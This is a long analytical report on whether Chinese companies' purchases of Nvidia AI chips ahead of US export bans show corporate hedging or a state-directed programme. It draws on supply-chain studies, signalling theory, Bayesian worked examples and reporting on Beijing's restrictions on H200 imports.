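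The RTX PRO 5500 orders of autumn 2026 fit the model well. A buyer that wants 100,000 cards and expects to receive only 5 to 10 percent of its order, the share Nvidia reportedly mentioned, should order one to two million. Buyers in China ordered six million cards, twice Nvidia's maximum world output for 2027. If they all inflated their orders this way, they actually wanted only 300,000 to 600,000 cards. Those would cost $3.4 billion to $6.8 billion, about a tenth or less of the $70 billion in the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China's massive $70 billion GPU order* (2026).

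Real demand was probably higher than that. Chinese companies had bought more than a million gaming and workstation cards in the previous year, when computing power was already scarce. Some buyers may also have ordered before they knew how severe the rationing would be. Real demand could be anywhere from several hundred thousand to six million, depending largely on how cheaply the buyers can cancel.

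Some evidence on how much rationing distorts orders comes from grocery stores. *Ration Gaming and the Bullwhip Effect* examined 73 stores that shared a supplier, using records for 3,251 products over 1,370 days. When the supplier ran low, the stores rushed to build up their own stocks, but this raised the study's measures of how volatile orders were relative to sales by only 6 to 19 percent. The effect may well be larger for AI chips, because a chip shortage hurts a cloud company more than a shortage of one product hurts a grocer. The result is still a reason not to assume that nine out of ten cards on order are fictitious.

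### Competition and resale among Chinese companies

The large Chinese buyers seem to have competed with one another. The Chinese outlet LatePost, as summarised by TMTPost, reported that ByteDance had ordered more than $1 billion of Nvidia chips by June 2023, perhaps as much as all commercial customers in China had ordered in 2022. It reportedly also ordered 70,000 A800s for 2024, costing $700 million. Even the largest internet companies relied on their existing relationships with Nvidia to obtain chips. One industry insider said negotiating with Nvidia's China office was quite different from talking to its chief executive, Jensen Huang.

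A government buying through these companies could have pooled their orders and negotiated once, which would probably have cost less. The separate purchases look more like rivals each fearing that the others would get the chips. Officials could still have encouraged the purchases, since a government that only wanted more chips in the country could let the companies compete for them.

ByteDance may even have sold chips to its competitors. In April 2025, the Chinese business outlet Caijing reported that Tencent had bought about 2 billion yuan worth of chips, mostly H20s, from ByteDance in the first quarter, according to Chen's *Tencent, Alibaba buy Nvidia GPUs from ByteDance stockpile, report says*. At $12,000 each, that would be about 23,000 H20s. Tencent wanted them for AI work including its chatbot, Yuanbao, and Alibaba reportedly bought some for similar reasons. ByteDance called the report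 "untrue". Chen's article appeared in the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns, but it relies on Caijing's anonymous sources and offers no separate confirmation.

Caijing put ByteDance's stockpile at about 100 billion yuan, or $13.7 billion. If the stockpile were all H20s, it would contain more than 1.1 million chips, about three quarters of ChinaTalk's estimate for the whole country. One company is unlikely to have received that many, so the total probably includes other equipment or undelivered orders, if it is accurate at all.

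If the sales did take place, they fit commercial hedging better than a national reserve. A company with more chips than it can use has reason to sell some of the surplus at a good price, whereas one holding chips for the state would have less reason to supply a rival's chatbot. Tencent was also ordering H20s from Nvidia that quarter, so if it bought chips from ByteDance as well, it probably needed them immediately rather than for storage.

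### Do companies outside China do the same?

If self-protection explains the Chinese purchases, we should also see companies elsewhere buy early when they expect a shortage or a price rise, and many have. *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains* (1997), a companion article for managers by Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, describes several cases. In the 1980s, computer companies that feared a shortage of memory chips placed duplicate orders with several suppliers, bought from whichever delivered first and cancelled the rest. When Hewlett-Packard rationed one of its laser printers, orders surged, and many resellers cancelled once the rationing ended. This cost Hewlett-Packard millions of dollars in excess stock and unnecessary capacity. Distributors of Motorola phones, who had run short in two consecutive Christmas seasons, ordered far too many towards the end of 1994.

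Buying ahead of a price rise is just as common. The same article cites an estimate that 80 percent of transactions between manufacturers and distributors in the American grocery trade were for goods bought before anyone needed them, usually because of a temporary discount. The article describes this as rational whenever the discount exceeds the cost of holding the goods. The same condition applies to buying chips early when a ban is certain. American importers also hurried goods into the country in early 2025, ahead of President Trump's tariffs.

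Ordering far in advance is also normal for Nvidia's customers. Qian reports that when Yicai asked about the $5 billion of Chinese orders in 2023, Nvidia replied that internet and cloud companies spend billions of dollars a year on data-centre equipment and often order many months ahead. Nvidia had an interest in making the orders sound routine, but its description also applies to American cloud companies.

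None of these buyers faced an export ban, so the comparison is imperfect. A reseller who runs out of printers loses a few months of sales, and an importer who misses a tariff deadline can still buy the goods at a higher price. A Chinese cloud company may lose legal access to the chips altogether, so it has a stronger commercial reason to stock up than the American companies had.

### Could commercial buyers still be serving the state?

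Commercial and state purposes may be hard to separate in China. Large companies there have Communist Party committees, and a 2017 law requires organisations to help with state intelligence work. A company might buy chips for its own profit while knowing that the government wanted it to.

Purchase records can't settle the matter when company and state want the same thing, but in 2026 they wanted different things. Although Chinese technology companies wanted H200s, about 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong in early November because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne. The United States had reportedly licensed up to 100,000 H200s for each company, but the companies had to keep most of them outside the mainland, James reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). Meanwhile, small quantities of chips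 were reaching the mainland through intermediaries and indirect routes, three people told Reuters.

Chinese companies kept seeking H200s while Beijing was holding them back, which they would not have done if they had been buying only on the government's behalf. At least part of the demand was therefore their own. This is weaker evidence about their purchases of H800s in 2023 and H20s in early 2025, because Beijing's policy may have been different then.

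Purchases that made no commercial sense would be stronger evidence of state direction. For example, a company might have paid far more than the protection was worth, or kept chips it could neither use nor profitably rent out while rivals were offering good prices for them. If Caijing's report is right, ByteDance did the opposite.

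## What can buying ahead of a ban reveal about its purpose?

Political scientists have long studied how governments judge each other's intentions when each has reasons to mislead the other. In 1970, Robert Jervis, an American scholar of international relations, distinguished signals from indices, as Snyder explains in *Robert Jervis*, a profile from 2000. The distinction helps in interpreting the chip purchases. A signal is something an actor says or does to convey a message, which may be easy to send whether or not it is true. An index is conduct that observers believe because it is too hard to fake or too closely tied to what the actor is.

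If a Chinese official said that companies were buying chips purely for business, that would be a signal, and an official with something to hide could say the same. Scrapping its bombers would be an index of a government's peaceful intentions, because a government planning an air war would keep them.

### Neither a message nor a clear index

Companies placed the H20 orders of early 2025 privately, and the public learned about them from anonymous sources. The orders were therefore not signals, and the buyers had little reason to advertise them, since publicity might have brought the ban forward.

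Spending billions of dollars on chips is an index up to a point. It shows that the buyers really wanted the chips, but not what they wanted them for. Yarhi-Milo, a political scientist who studies how states assess their adversaries, describes an action as costly if it uses up significant resources that the state can't recover or severely limits its later choices. Buying chips early does little of either, because the owner can use or sell the chips and can change what it runs on them.

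An index is useful when one kind of actor would lose much more by the conduct than another. Scrapping bombers would ruin an aggressor's plans but do far less harm to a peaceful state. Buying H20s before a deadline could save money for a cloud company protecting its business, and would also save money for a government programme. Even a purchase that wasted a lot of money would reveal little if a company would lose as much on it as a ministry.

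Jervis also examined how actors manipulate indices once they know what observers are looking for. A government that wanted hidden military capacity could buy chips through cloud companies, whose orders attract less suspicion. Ordinary-looking purchases therefore can't rule out a state programme.

### How far a buying surge should change anyone's mind

A likelihood ratio measures how much more probable an observation is under one explanation than under another. If the ratio is 1, the observation does not help to choose between the two explanations, however dramatic it looks.

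Suppose, with numbers chosen only for illustration, that an analyst starts with a 10 percent chance that a state programme is behind the purchases and a 90 percent chance that companies are only hedging. The analyst thinks a buying surge before a ban is 95 percent likely if there is a programme and 90 percent likely if there is only hedging. The likelihood ratio is 95 divided by 90, or about 1.06.

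Of 2,000 hypothetical countries in China's position, 200 have a programme, and 190 of those show a surge. The other 1,800 are only hedging, and 1,620 of those show a surge. Of the 1,810 countries with a surge, 190 have a programme, which is 10.5 percent. Seeing a surge therefore raises an analyst's estimate of the chance of a programme by half a percentage point, from 10 percent to 10.5 percent.

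Suppose the analyst then observes something five times as likely under hedging as under a programme, such as the government delaying imports that its companies want. If this happens in half of the hedging cases and a tenth of the programme cases, 810 hedging cases and 19 programme cases remain. The chance of a programme falls to about 2 percent.

Further surges would add little evidence. The analyst, starting from 10 percent, would need about 41 of them to reach 50 percent, and each would have to be independent of the others. The Chinese surges aren't independent, since many of the same companies placed the orders and remembered the previous ban. A single observation that was nine times more likely with a programme than without one would also raise the probability from 10 to 50 percent.

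An analyst's starting estimate affects the conclusion much more than the surge does. An analyst who starts at 50 percent rises to 51 percent after the surge and falls to 17 percent after the second observation. Two people who start with different estimates can therefore agree about what the purchases show and still disagree about China's intent.

Intelligence analysts tried something similar during the Cold War. The CIA's *Study in Indications Methodology* weighted 28 possible warning signs, including building shelters and converting factories from civilian to military goods, against each of seven hypotheses. Each weight expressed how acceptable a hypothesis was once the sign had appeared. A likelihood ratio instead uses how probable the sign would be if each hypothesis were true, which makes it harder for analysts to count their existing beliefs as part of the new evidence.

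### When the expected ban causes the buying

The 90 percent figure for hedging is so high because a company that expects a ban has a strong reason to buy, and Washington creates that reason by threatening one. The more credible the threat, the more likely an ordinary company is to stock up, and the less its stockpiling reveals about its intent.

In *Whack-a-Chip*, Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024), researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote that Chinese companies stockpile whenever they expect new restrictions. They added that talk of regulating the H20 might lead to more stockpiling in the following months. Within about five months, Chinese companies had reportedly ordered $16 billion of the chips. The researchers did not need to assume a state programme to predict this, but someone who believed in one could have made the same prediction.

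The danger is that export controls and stockpiling reinforce each other. Officials discuss a control, companies hear of it and place large orders, and newspapers report a stockpile. Anyone in Washington who sees the stockpile as hostile preparation then has a new argument for the next control, and companies that went through the last round will order sooner. According to Snyder, Jervis found that leaders tend to overestimate how much their opponents intend the harm they cause, and to underestimate how much opponents are reacting to the leaders' own moves. Jervis is also known for his work on the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to make itself safer make others less safe, so states with no wish to attack can end up in an arms race.

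There is good evidence that expected controls led companies to buy chips early, but less evidence that early buying led to the controls. BIS cited stockpiling as a reason for giving short notice, but it gave other reasons for the controls themselves. Washington might well have imposed them even if no company had bought chips early.

The loop also doesn't prove that the hostile reading is wrong. Snyder notes that Jervis did not recommend conciliation as a simple cure, because real conflicts of interest often accompany the misunderstandings. The United States could have good reasons to keep chips from China even if every buyer so far had been hedging.

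### Purposes that change or overlap

A purchase is also poor evidence of purpose because the purpose may change after delivery. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that export controls rest on the assumption that someone can check who is using a chip, and for what, after its sale. The controls provide no way to check this. Chips are easier to repurpose than most goods, because doing so requires little more than new software.

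The worked example ignored the possibility that companies hedge while the state also pursues its own aims. Suppose the initial 10 percent covers two possibilities of 5 percent each. In the first, the government directs the companies' purchases. In the second, the companies hedge on their own initiative while the military runs a small programme with chips it gets elsewhere. The companies would behave the same way in the second case as under pure hedging, so neither the surge nor the later observation counts against it.

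With the same illustrative probabilities, the chance that the government is directing the companies falls from 5 percent to about 1 percent, but the chance of a small programme alongside them stays at about 5 percent. Concluding that the chance of any programme had dropped to 2 percent would be a serious mistake, because evidence that ByteDance or Tencent behaves commercially does not show whether a military institute that needs only a few thousand chips is also buying them.

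### The argument over grain, oil and metals

Analysts have argued for longer and in more detail about China's stocks of basic commodities than about its stocks of AI chips. They disagree about whether the commodity stocks are a sign of a coming war over Taiwan, the self-governing island that Beijing claims. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which Congress created in 2000 to report on the security implications of trade with China, held a hearing on the subject in June 2024.

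In *Energy Stockpiling as A China Strategic Warning Indicator*, Collins (2024) of Rice University's Baker Institute testified that stockpiles could give useful warning. Collins noted that Nazi Germany nearly doubled its coal production between 1933 and 1939. China can store about 1.8 billion barrels of crude oil, roughly 30 percent more than the United States, although Americans use about 25 percent more oil. In a statement on minerals, Wischer (2024) cited a 1984 US intelligence estimate that called "stockpiling in unusual quantities" a potentially important sign of Warsaw Pact war preparations. Wischer concluded that stockpiling by China's central government could be one indicator of an invasion.

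Collins's own historical cases show why a build-up is weak evidence by itself. Collins looked for comparable expansions of energy production over the past century and found only four that mattered globally: Germany's in the 1930s, Saudi Arabia's before the 1973 oil embargo, the American shale boom of the 2010s, and China's increase in coal output after the pandemic. Only the German one came before a war of conquest. Four cases are too few to reliably estimate how often such expansions precede wars of conquest, but two of them were large booms with obvious economic explanations.

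The more useful part of the testimony is a list of seven warning signs. Some concern quantity, such as tanks more than 65 percent full, when the big state oil companies usually keep them 55 to 65 percent full. Others concern conduct that makes little commercial sense. An oil company that expects prices to rise will fill its tanks, but it has no obvious reason to move fuel into depots within 500 miles of Taiwan or to interfere with the satellites that measure storage, so signs of this second kind would have high likelihood ratios.

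The USCC's *China's New Measures for Control, Mobilization, and Resilience* (2024) called China's economic preparations "complicated indicators" of its intentions. Storing food and fuel would help China survive an American blockade, but the government might also do it because it remembered the famine of 1959 to 1961 and the energy shortages of 2021. The USCC found no evidence that China was preparing for an imminent war, though it judged the country much better prepared for war than it had been five years earlier.

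It also argued that the stocks would weaken American deterrence even if China's motives were entirely domestic, because the United States could no longer rely as much on China's need for seaborne oil. *China's measures to reduce exposure of key resources to external disruptions* (2025), by the defence intelligence company Janes, set out to assess whether China would invade within six to twelve months. Its main finding was that the grain and oil measures probably undermined deterrence, an effect that would not depend on the motive behind them.

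People who doubt that China is stockpiling for war offer more ordinary explanations. One analyst told the Singaporean broadcaster CNA that all prudent countries stockpile essential goods. Another, Han-Shen Lin of the consultancy The Asia Group, said China simply sets its safe minimum higher, which other countries may find alarming. The Economist's *China stockpiles oil, metals and food* traced the recent buying to early 2024, when officials saw that Donald Trump might return to office and wanted to limit their exposure to sanctions and tariffs. The magazine's earlier article, *Why is Xi Jinping building secret commodity stockpiles in China*, listed Trump's 2018 tariffs as one of three events that had led to more stockpiling. Here too, American pressure seems to have caused some of the buying that worries Americans.

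China imported a record 11.6 million barrels of crude a day in 2025. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *Gulf crisis tests China's energy stockpile* attributes China's stockpiling to low prices and a global glut as well as to geopolitical tension.

In 2026 the war with Iran nearly closed the Strait of Hormuz, and China began to use its stockpiled oil. According to Energy Connects' *China Taps Commercial Oil Stockpiles to Help Weather Gulf Shock* (2026), a Bloomberg story from June, analysts expected China to draw about a million barrels a day from commercial stocks, roughly a third of the supply it had lost. Precautionary reserves are meant for such emergencies, and this one had nothing to do with Taiwan.

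Analysts still disagree about what China's oil reserve is for. ChinaTalk's *China and the Iran War Oil Shock That Wasn't* lists several theories of Beijing's conduct during the war, including that it was rehearsing for a blockade during a Taiwan crisis. In the New York Times, *China Stockpiled Oil, and Now It Could Dominate the Energy Landscape* (Elliott and Bradsher, 2026) reports that China cut off fuel exports to its neighbours early in the war. Former US officials told the newspaper that the threat of an oil cutoff might no longer deter Beijing from attacking Taiwan. RAND, a research organisation, judges that China built its reserve mainly against supply disruptions but could come to use it as leverage over other countries. If it did, the reserve's purpose would have changed after China bought the oil.

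The comparison with chips is imperfect, mainly because the buyers differ. A state agency oversees China's strategic oil reserve, and Collins reports that three big state companies control most of the crude storage. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent are private companies that want the chips for their own services. Their orders are therefore even more ambiguous evidence of state intentions than state-owned oil stocks are.

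Chips also differ from oil in that they can be used for years without being used up. A country under blockade could keep running the accelerators already in its data centres, so a government that wanted a wartime reserve would not have to store chips in a warehouse, where they lose value as better ones come out. A large stock of idle chips would therefore be more surprising than a large stock of oil, and the absence of one would not show that Beijing had no wartime plans for the chips in use.

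### Who reads the chip purchases which way

Few people have taken an explicit position on whether the timing of the chip purchases reveals a state programme. Most public statements are about related topics, such as China's AI ambitions, smuggling, or whether export controls work.

The US House Select Committee on China comes closest to treating the stockpiling as state strategy. Its press release for an April 2026 investigation, *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* (2026), says that Beijing wants control of every layer of AI technology partly "to strengthen its military". The summary of findings in the committee's *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* (2026) groups lawful bulk purchases of chips with smuggling and fraud as parts of a Chinese campaign.

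That summary calls the buyer "China", which doesn't distinguish the government from the companies that placed the orders. A company's lawful order is evidence of a national campaign only if the government was involved in it, and the size of the purchases can't show that. The committee may still be right about Beijing's aims.

*US commission says China's military is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips* (Stan, 2026) describes the USCC's annual report of 18 November 2026, which found that the military is trying to get Nvidia's best chips for AI and that export controls keep it behind. This would be direct evidence of military demand, but it would not show that the internet companies placed their earlier orders to meet that demand.

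Research institutes differ over what the Chinese state wants. The Center for a New American Security (2026), a Washington think tank, writes that the Communist Party treats advanced AI as essential to its military modernisation and political control, and seeks a hardware advantage through banned chips. Chips bought before a ban were still legal, so this claim bears more on smuggling than on stockpiling. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution researcher, told the House committee that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. If that is right, it is evidence against a centrally run race to build such a system, but it hardly weakens the case that the chips were meant for military AI or a reserve.

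In testimony published by the USCC, Lohn (2026) called China's incentives to steal American AI technology "mixed" and noted that Beijing has restricted chip purchases. Gupta and colleagues present stockpiling as a response by companies to expected restrictions, but they also list it with illegal imports as a way Chinese firms get around the controls. A reader could therefore see stockpiling as either preparation for the controls or evasion of them.

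Nvidia has said little about its customers' motives beyond telling the Chinese outlet Yicai in 2023 that cloud companies everywhere order equipment months ahead. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that China already has enough computing power to build frontier AI, according to ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*. His argument is about whether the controls achieve anything, and Nvidia would gain from looser ones.

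The Chinese government does not seem to have explained the purchases publicly. A commentary in the state-run Global Times, reposted by the Pan-African News Wire (2025), quotes a professor at China Foreign Affairs University who called the USCC's 2025 report "highly politicized" and accused it of starting from its conclusions. His complaint concerns the Commission's general approach and does not address why Chinese companies bought chips early. An official denial would be weak evidence anyway, since the government could issue one whatever the purpose of the purchases.

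### Observations that could separate the two readings

Better evidence would have to come from conduct that only one of the two readings predicts, and the government's own conduct is an obvious place to look. A ministry building a national reserve would probably help foreign chips into the country, pay for them or decide who gets them. If the government obstructs imports that Chinese companies want, it is less likely to be building a reserve of Nvidia chips, although it might still be backing a programme that runs on Chinese chips.

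Stockpiled parts may reveal more about a buyer's purpose than finished accelerators do. A cloud company can install an H20, but loose memory chips are useful only to a manufacturer. The research group Epoch AI reports that Huawei is using stockpiled foreign memory alongside Chinese supplies to make its own accelerators. This stockpile serves China's self-reliance policy, so it ties the buying more closely to a government aim, though one that Beijing has openly declared. Huawei also has a commercial motive, which is to protect its business.

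Concealment is hard to interpret because anyone who imports banned chips has to hide the fact from the United States, whether the customer is a hospital or a missile laboratory. It would mean more if a buyer hid legal purchases, or if someone went to unusual trouble to disguise the final user.

Evidence about end users is the most direct evidence of whether the chips were used for military AI. A contract to supply accelerators to an army research institute would show that the military had obtained some. To link that contract to stockpiling before a ban, investigators would also have to trace the chips to orders placed during the stockpiling and find out whether anyone had intended the transfer from the start.

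The last observation is surplus capacity. If China had far more working chips than its companies' known services and training runs could use, some of the extra chips might belong to an undisclosed programme. If the chips were idle, they might be a reserve, especially if their owners left them unused while customers were paying high prices for computing power. Chips can also sit idle because a building has no electricity yet, so an analyst would need to know how long they had been idle and why.

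## Does the Chinese government encourage or restrain the purchases?

Since late 2024, the Chinese government has mostly held back purchases of Nvidia chips. It began with advice that companies largely ignored, and by 2026 it was deciding which of them could import H200s and how many. That November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large imports. A government collecting Nvidia chips for a national reserve would have been very unlikely to leave them there. The delay is much weaker evidence about military projects or about purchases before 2024.

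Beijing has published few of its instructions, so most accounts of the policy rely on unnamed officials and company employees.

### Advice against the H20

*Nvidia shares fall and its Chinese rivals soar* (Meyer, 2024) describes a September 2024 Bloomberg report that Chinese regulators were steering AI companies away from the H20, then the most powerful chip Nvidia could sell in China. The advice had little visible effect, since Chinese companies reportedly placed their $16 billion of H20 orders within the next six months. One reason may be that Chinese alternatives were hard to get. Meyer writes that a source told Reuters Huawei was delivering its chips too slowly for ByteDance.

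The orders therefore went against what regulators had reportedly asked for, which makes it less likely that the government directed the buying. But the government doesn't seem to have tried very hard to stop it either. Nvidia delivered several hundred thousand H20s in early 2025, and if officials had strongly objected, they could have blocked the shipments, as they later did with the H200.

Beijing took a harder line that summer, as Washington was preparing to license the H20 again. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain the risk of "backdoors" (hidden ways for an outsider to get into the chip) in the H20. The regulator noted that US lawmakers wanted exported chips to have tracking functions. It also said American AI experts had revealed that the technology to locate Nvidia's chips and shut them down remotely was already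 mature, TRT World reports.

Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody remote access or control, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, which adds that Chinese law does not usually treat a summons as a penalty. The regulator asked for an explanation and did not announce that it had found a backdoor. The American proposals to require tracking functions don't show that the H20 had a backdoor, since lawmakers would have less need to require functions that chips already had. Still, a data centre may run the same chips for five years or more, and its owner can't know what Washington will require of Nvidia in that time.

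In August the government was reportedly telling data-centre operators to buy at least half their chips from Chinese manufacturers, according to PC Gamer's *Raising a digital digit to Nvidia*. Late that month, Nvidia estimated that it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s to China that quarter if "geopolitical" issues were resolved (Fortune, 2025). It sold about $50 million worth, according to VectorShift's summary of the company's November earnings call. At $12,000 each, that is roughly 4,000 chips, compared with the 380,000 or so that Chinese customers bought in ten weeks at the start of the year.

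Beijing may not be the only cause of this collapse. Washington had announced that it would take 15 percent of the proceeds from such sales, but by late August it had not published a regulation to do so. VectorShift also mentions growing competition in China. But Chinese companies had badly wanted H20s in the spring and were desperate for computing power again a year later, so a sudden loss of interest is unlikely to explain a fall of about 99 percent.

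### Foreign chips in state-funded data centres

In November 2025 Reuters reported that new data centres with any state funding could use only Chinese-made AI chips. The story, which Free Malaysia Today carried as *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025), cited two unnamed sources. Regulators had told projects less than 30 percent complete to remove any foreign chips they had installed and cancel plans to buy more. They would decide case by case on projects further along, according to investingLive's *China bans foreign AI chips in state-funded data centres* (2025).

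The government does not appear to have published the text of this guidance, and its starting date is uncertain. Global Trade Alert's *China* (2025), an entry in a database of trade measures, dates the ban to 5 November but says the government "reportedly" ordered it. Reuters published its story that same day and said that regulators had issued their orders in the preceding weeks.

If the report is right, it counts against the idea that China keeps a state reserve of Nvidia chips. State-funded data centres would be a natural place to keep one, but the government was ordering the chips removed from them.

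The order to remove foreign chips also suggests that some state-funded projects had been installing them until then, so public money had probably paid for some Nvidia chips. Chinese data-centre projects have received about $100 billion in state funding since 2021, according to PC Gamer, though it is unclear how many of them the ban affects. Governments also subsidise data centres for ordinary economic reasons, so the funding doesn't show that the purchases were part of a state programme.

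### Stopping a rush for the H200

President Trump's decision in December 2025 to allow H200 sales gave Chinese companies another reason to buy quickly, since Washington might reverse it. In the first full week of January 2026, Beijing asked some of them to halt their orders while it decided whether to allow the chips in and on what conditions. It wanted to discourage companies from rushing to stockpile American chips before it decided, according to a report by The Information described in RTÉ's *China asks some tech firms to halt Nvidia orders*.

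This is the most direct evidence so far of the government's attitude to stockpiling. Officials expected companies to stockpile on their own initiative and tried to prevent it. The request also served the self-reliance policy. The Information reported that the government was expected to require companies to buy Chinese AI chips.

The account rests on anonymous sources, but later events fit it. In May, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the company did not know whether Beijing would allow any H200 imports. By then Washington had approved sales to ten Chinese companies. In mid-July Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had reached the mainland and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

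### Rationing

By the time Kessler testified, Beijing had begun to relent. The Information reported on 8 July that officials had told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s. Each company would have to say how many it needed and why. The government was still working out the total, which might be less than 200,000, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). AsiaOne adds that the permissions were for training models, and that officials wanted companies to prioritise Chinese chips for inference.

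*Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) confirms part of this through a separate source, who said the government planned to let selected companies buy limited numbers of the chips. Companies would also have to explain why a Chinese chip would not meet their needs. Analysts told the newspaper Beijing was probably looking for a "middle-ground solution" that would ease a shortage of training chips while Chinese manufacturers caught up.

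The first sizeable deliveries followed in August, when ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, based on a Financial Times report, says every purchase needs approval from the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency. Regulators told companies they could ship other H200s to Hong Kong and use them there, according to Now Finance's *中國傳准輝達H200晶片進口 字節騰訊各獲1萬枚*. Hong Kong doesn't have enough data centres or electricity to run many of them.

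The reported numbers measure quite different things:

| H200s | Number | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| US licences | Up to 1,000,000 | The most that ten approved companies could buy, at up to 100,000 each |
| Hong Kong, November 2026 | About 600,000 | Chips in storage, waiting for import approval |
| Beijing's limit, July 2026 | Possibly under 200,000 | Purchases that the government might permit in total |
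| Each of several large companies | About 10,000 | Chips received |

DeepSeek trained V3 on about 2,000 chips of similar speed to the H200, so 10,000 H200s can do a lot for one company. But 200,000 is a modest number for the whole industry. According to the Straits Times, a single data centre can use more than 400,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

### Who owns the chips in Hong Kong?

The 600,000 H200s that press reports call a stockpile may not belong to Chinese companies. In August, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia was holding about 500,000 H200s, mostly for Chinese customers.

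Nvidia's accounts also suggest that Chinese companies had paid for only a small part of the stock. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips and related products from the H200's generation in the quarter to 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). If Chinese companies had bought all 600,000 chips for that sum, they would have paid $4,000 each, a third of the reported price of the much weaker H20. If they had bought 100,000, or 10,000 for each of the ten approved companies, the price would have been a more believable $24,000 each.

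Most of the chips in Hong Kong probably still belonged to Nvidia or its distributors. If Kessler was right in July, nearly all of them had arrived within four months, so someone evidently expected Beijing to let them into mainland China. Lenovo and other Nvidia partners expected the same in August, when they told Chinese customers they could order H200 products again.

The wait may now be long. Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said on 17 November that the company was no longer shipping these chips to China, and did not explain why. Beijing's restrictions are one possible reason, but Nvidia was also under pressure in Washington, so the halt is poor evidence of what Beijing wants. Tao and Chi (2026) report in *Nvidia rules out Huang’s return, forms export compliance panel* that Nvidia's board had just set up a committee on national security and export controls.

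### How far the restraint counts against a state programme

The chips in Hong Kong amount to roughly 600,000 H100e. By approving the imports, Beijing could have more than doubled the Nvidia computing power that Chinese companies had legally bought by April 2025, and the companies were eager to pay. A government that wanted a reserve of Nvidia hardware for a war or blockade would have had strong reason to approve them.

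Beijing probably did not intend the chips in Hong Kong as a reserve. If it had, it would at least have let Chinese companies complete the purchases. Hong Kong is part of China but has its own customs border, so Beijing could let the chips into the mainland at short notice in a crisis, and Nvidia would bear the cost of holding them until then. But Washington could order Nvidia to take back any chips it still owned, perhaps during that same crisis.

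The government's restraint is weaker evidence against a centrally run effort to build frontier AI. Such an effort might need fewer than 600,000 chips, and it would need them for training, the use that Beijing has permitted. But how the government allocated the chips doesn't fit such an effort very well. It gave several rival companies about 10,000 H200s each, and those companies train their own competing models. A state trying to match the best American models under its own direction would more likely have given 100,000 to one laboratory.

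The blocked imports hardly matter for military AI, because a project that needs a few thousand accelerators could get them from any one of the approved companies or from the small quantities that reach the mainland through intermediaries.

There is also little evidence of how the government viewed earlier purchases. Regulators had reportedly discouraged H20 purchases before the rush of early 2025, but no comparable report covers the A800 and H800 orders of 2023. Beijing might have welcomed those orders when Chinese alternatives were scarcer, then changed its position as Huawei's output grew.

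### Other reasons to hold back

The government directs the market fairly intrusively even as it restrains purchases. It chooses which companies get H200s, asks what the chips are for and favours one use over another. Nothing in this suggests that it told companies to buy, since the NDRC was selecting among purchases they had already chosen to make. Still, a planning agency that can refuse any import can steer the country's AI research without buying chips itself, and a conditional approval could come close to an instruction.

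Beijing may also be bargaining. If it appears not to need the H200, Washington may offer something better, such as Blackwell chips, or make concessions elsewhere in the trade talks. On this view, the government is hiding that it wants Nvidia's chips as much as its companies do.

The Chinese government evidently does not object to Chinese companies using Nvidia chips as such. On 17 November 2026 the Commerce Ministry protested against new US restrictions on remote access and on chip exports to five countries. Tao and Chi, in the state-run Global Times, quote a ministry spokesperson expressing "strong dissatisfaction and firm opposition". The ministry was defending Chinese companies' access to computing power abroad, much of it from Nvidia chips, while Beijing was keeping Nvidia's chips out of the mainland.

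But protecting Chinese chipmakers would explain this combination equally well, because a company that rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia still has a reason to buy Huawei chips for its own data centres. Bargaining also doesn't explain the advice against the H20 in September 2024, when Washington was still tightening its controls and had little to offer. Delay is also risky for a government that badly wants the chips, because the offer may disappear, and Nvidia's shipments did stop in November, whatever the reason.

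The fear of remote shutdown is harder to assess. It could be sincere, or a pretext for protecting Chinese manufacturers. Officials have given both reasons for the delays to the H200, according to The Straits Times. The rule for state-funded data centres and the preference for Chinese chips in inference fit either motive. Fear of a shutdown could explain the inference preference because switching off inference chips would immediately stop a service such as a bank's customer support, whereas losing training chips would delay a company's next model.

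The Hong Kong arrangement fits a desire to support Chinese chipmakers better than a fear of shutdown. Anyone able to shut down an H200 in Shenzhen could presumably do the same in Hong Kong, so a government worried mainly about shutdown would gain little by letting its companies use the chips there. The Financial Times' sources said Beijing wanted the chips kept outside the mainland to support Chinese chipmakers.

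If the fear is sincere, the government would want Chinese chips for its army, intelligence services and any wartime reserve. It could then run a large programme on those chips while leaving the H200s in Hong Kong.

### Do ministries and local governments act as one?

This report has so far used "Beijing" to mean several agencies with different jobs. The internet regulator warned about backdoors, the NDRC approves H200 purchases, and the Commerce Ministry complains when Washington restricts them. These positions could all be part of one coordinated policy, or the agencies could disagree, with some more worried about AI companies short of computing power and others about chipmakers short of customers. Between January and July 2026, the government went from halting orders to granting limited permissions. That looks more like weighing those interests than carrying out a fixed plan to acquire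 chips.

Central policy also doesn't control everything that public bodies buy. State-funded data centres were apparently installing foreign chips a year after regulators began to discourage the H20. EconoTimes reported in 2026 that a university had bought two H200s. The purchase is trivial and may have had approval, but it shows that there was still demand for Nvidia chips in the public sector.

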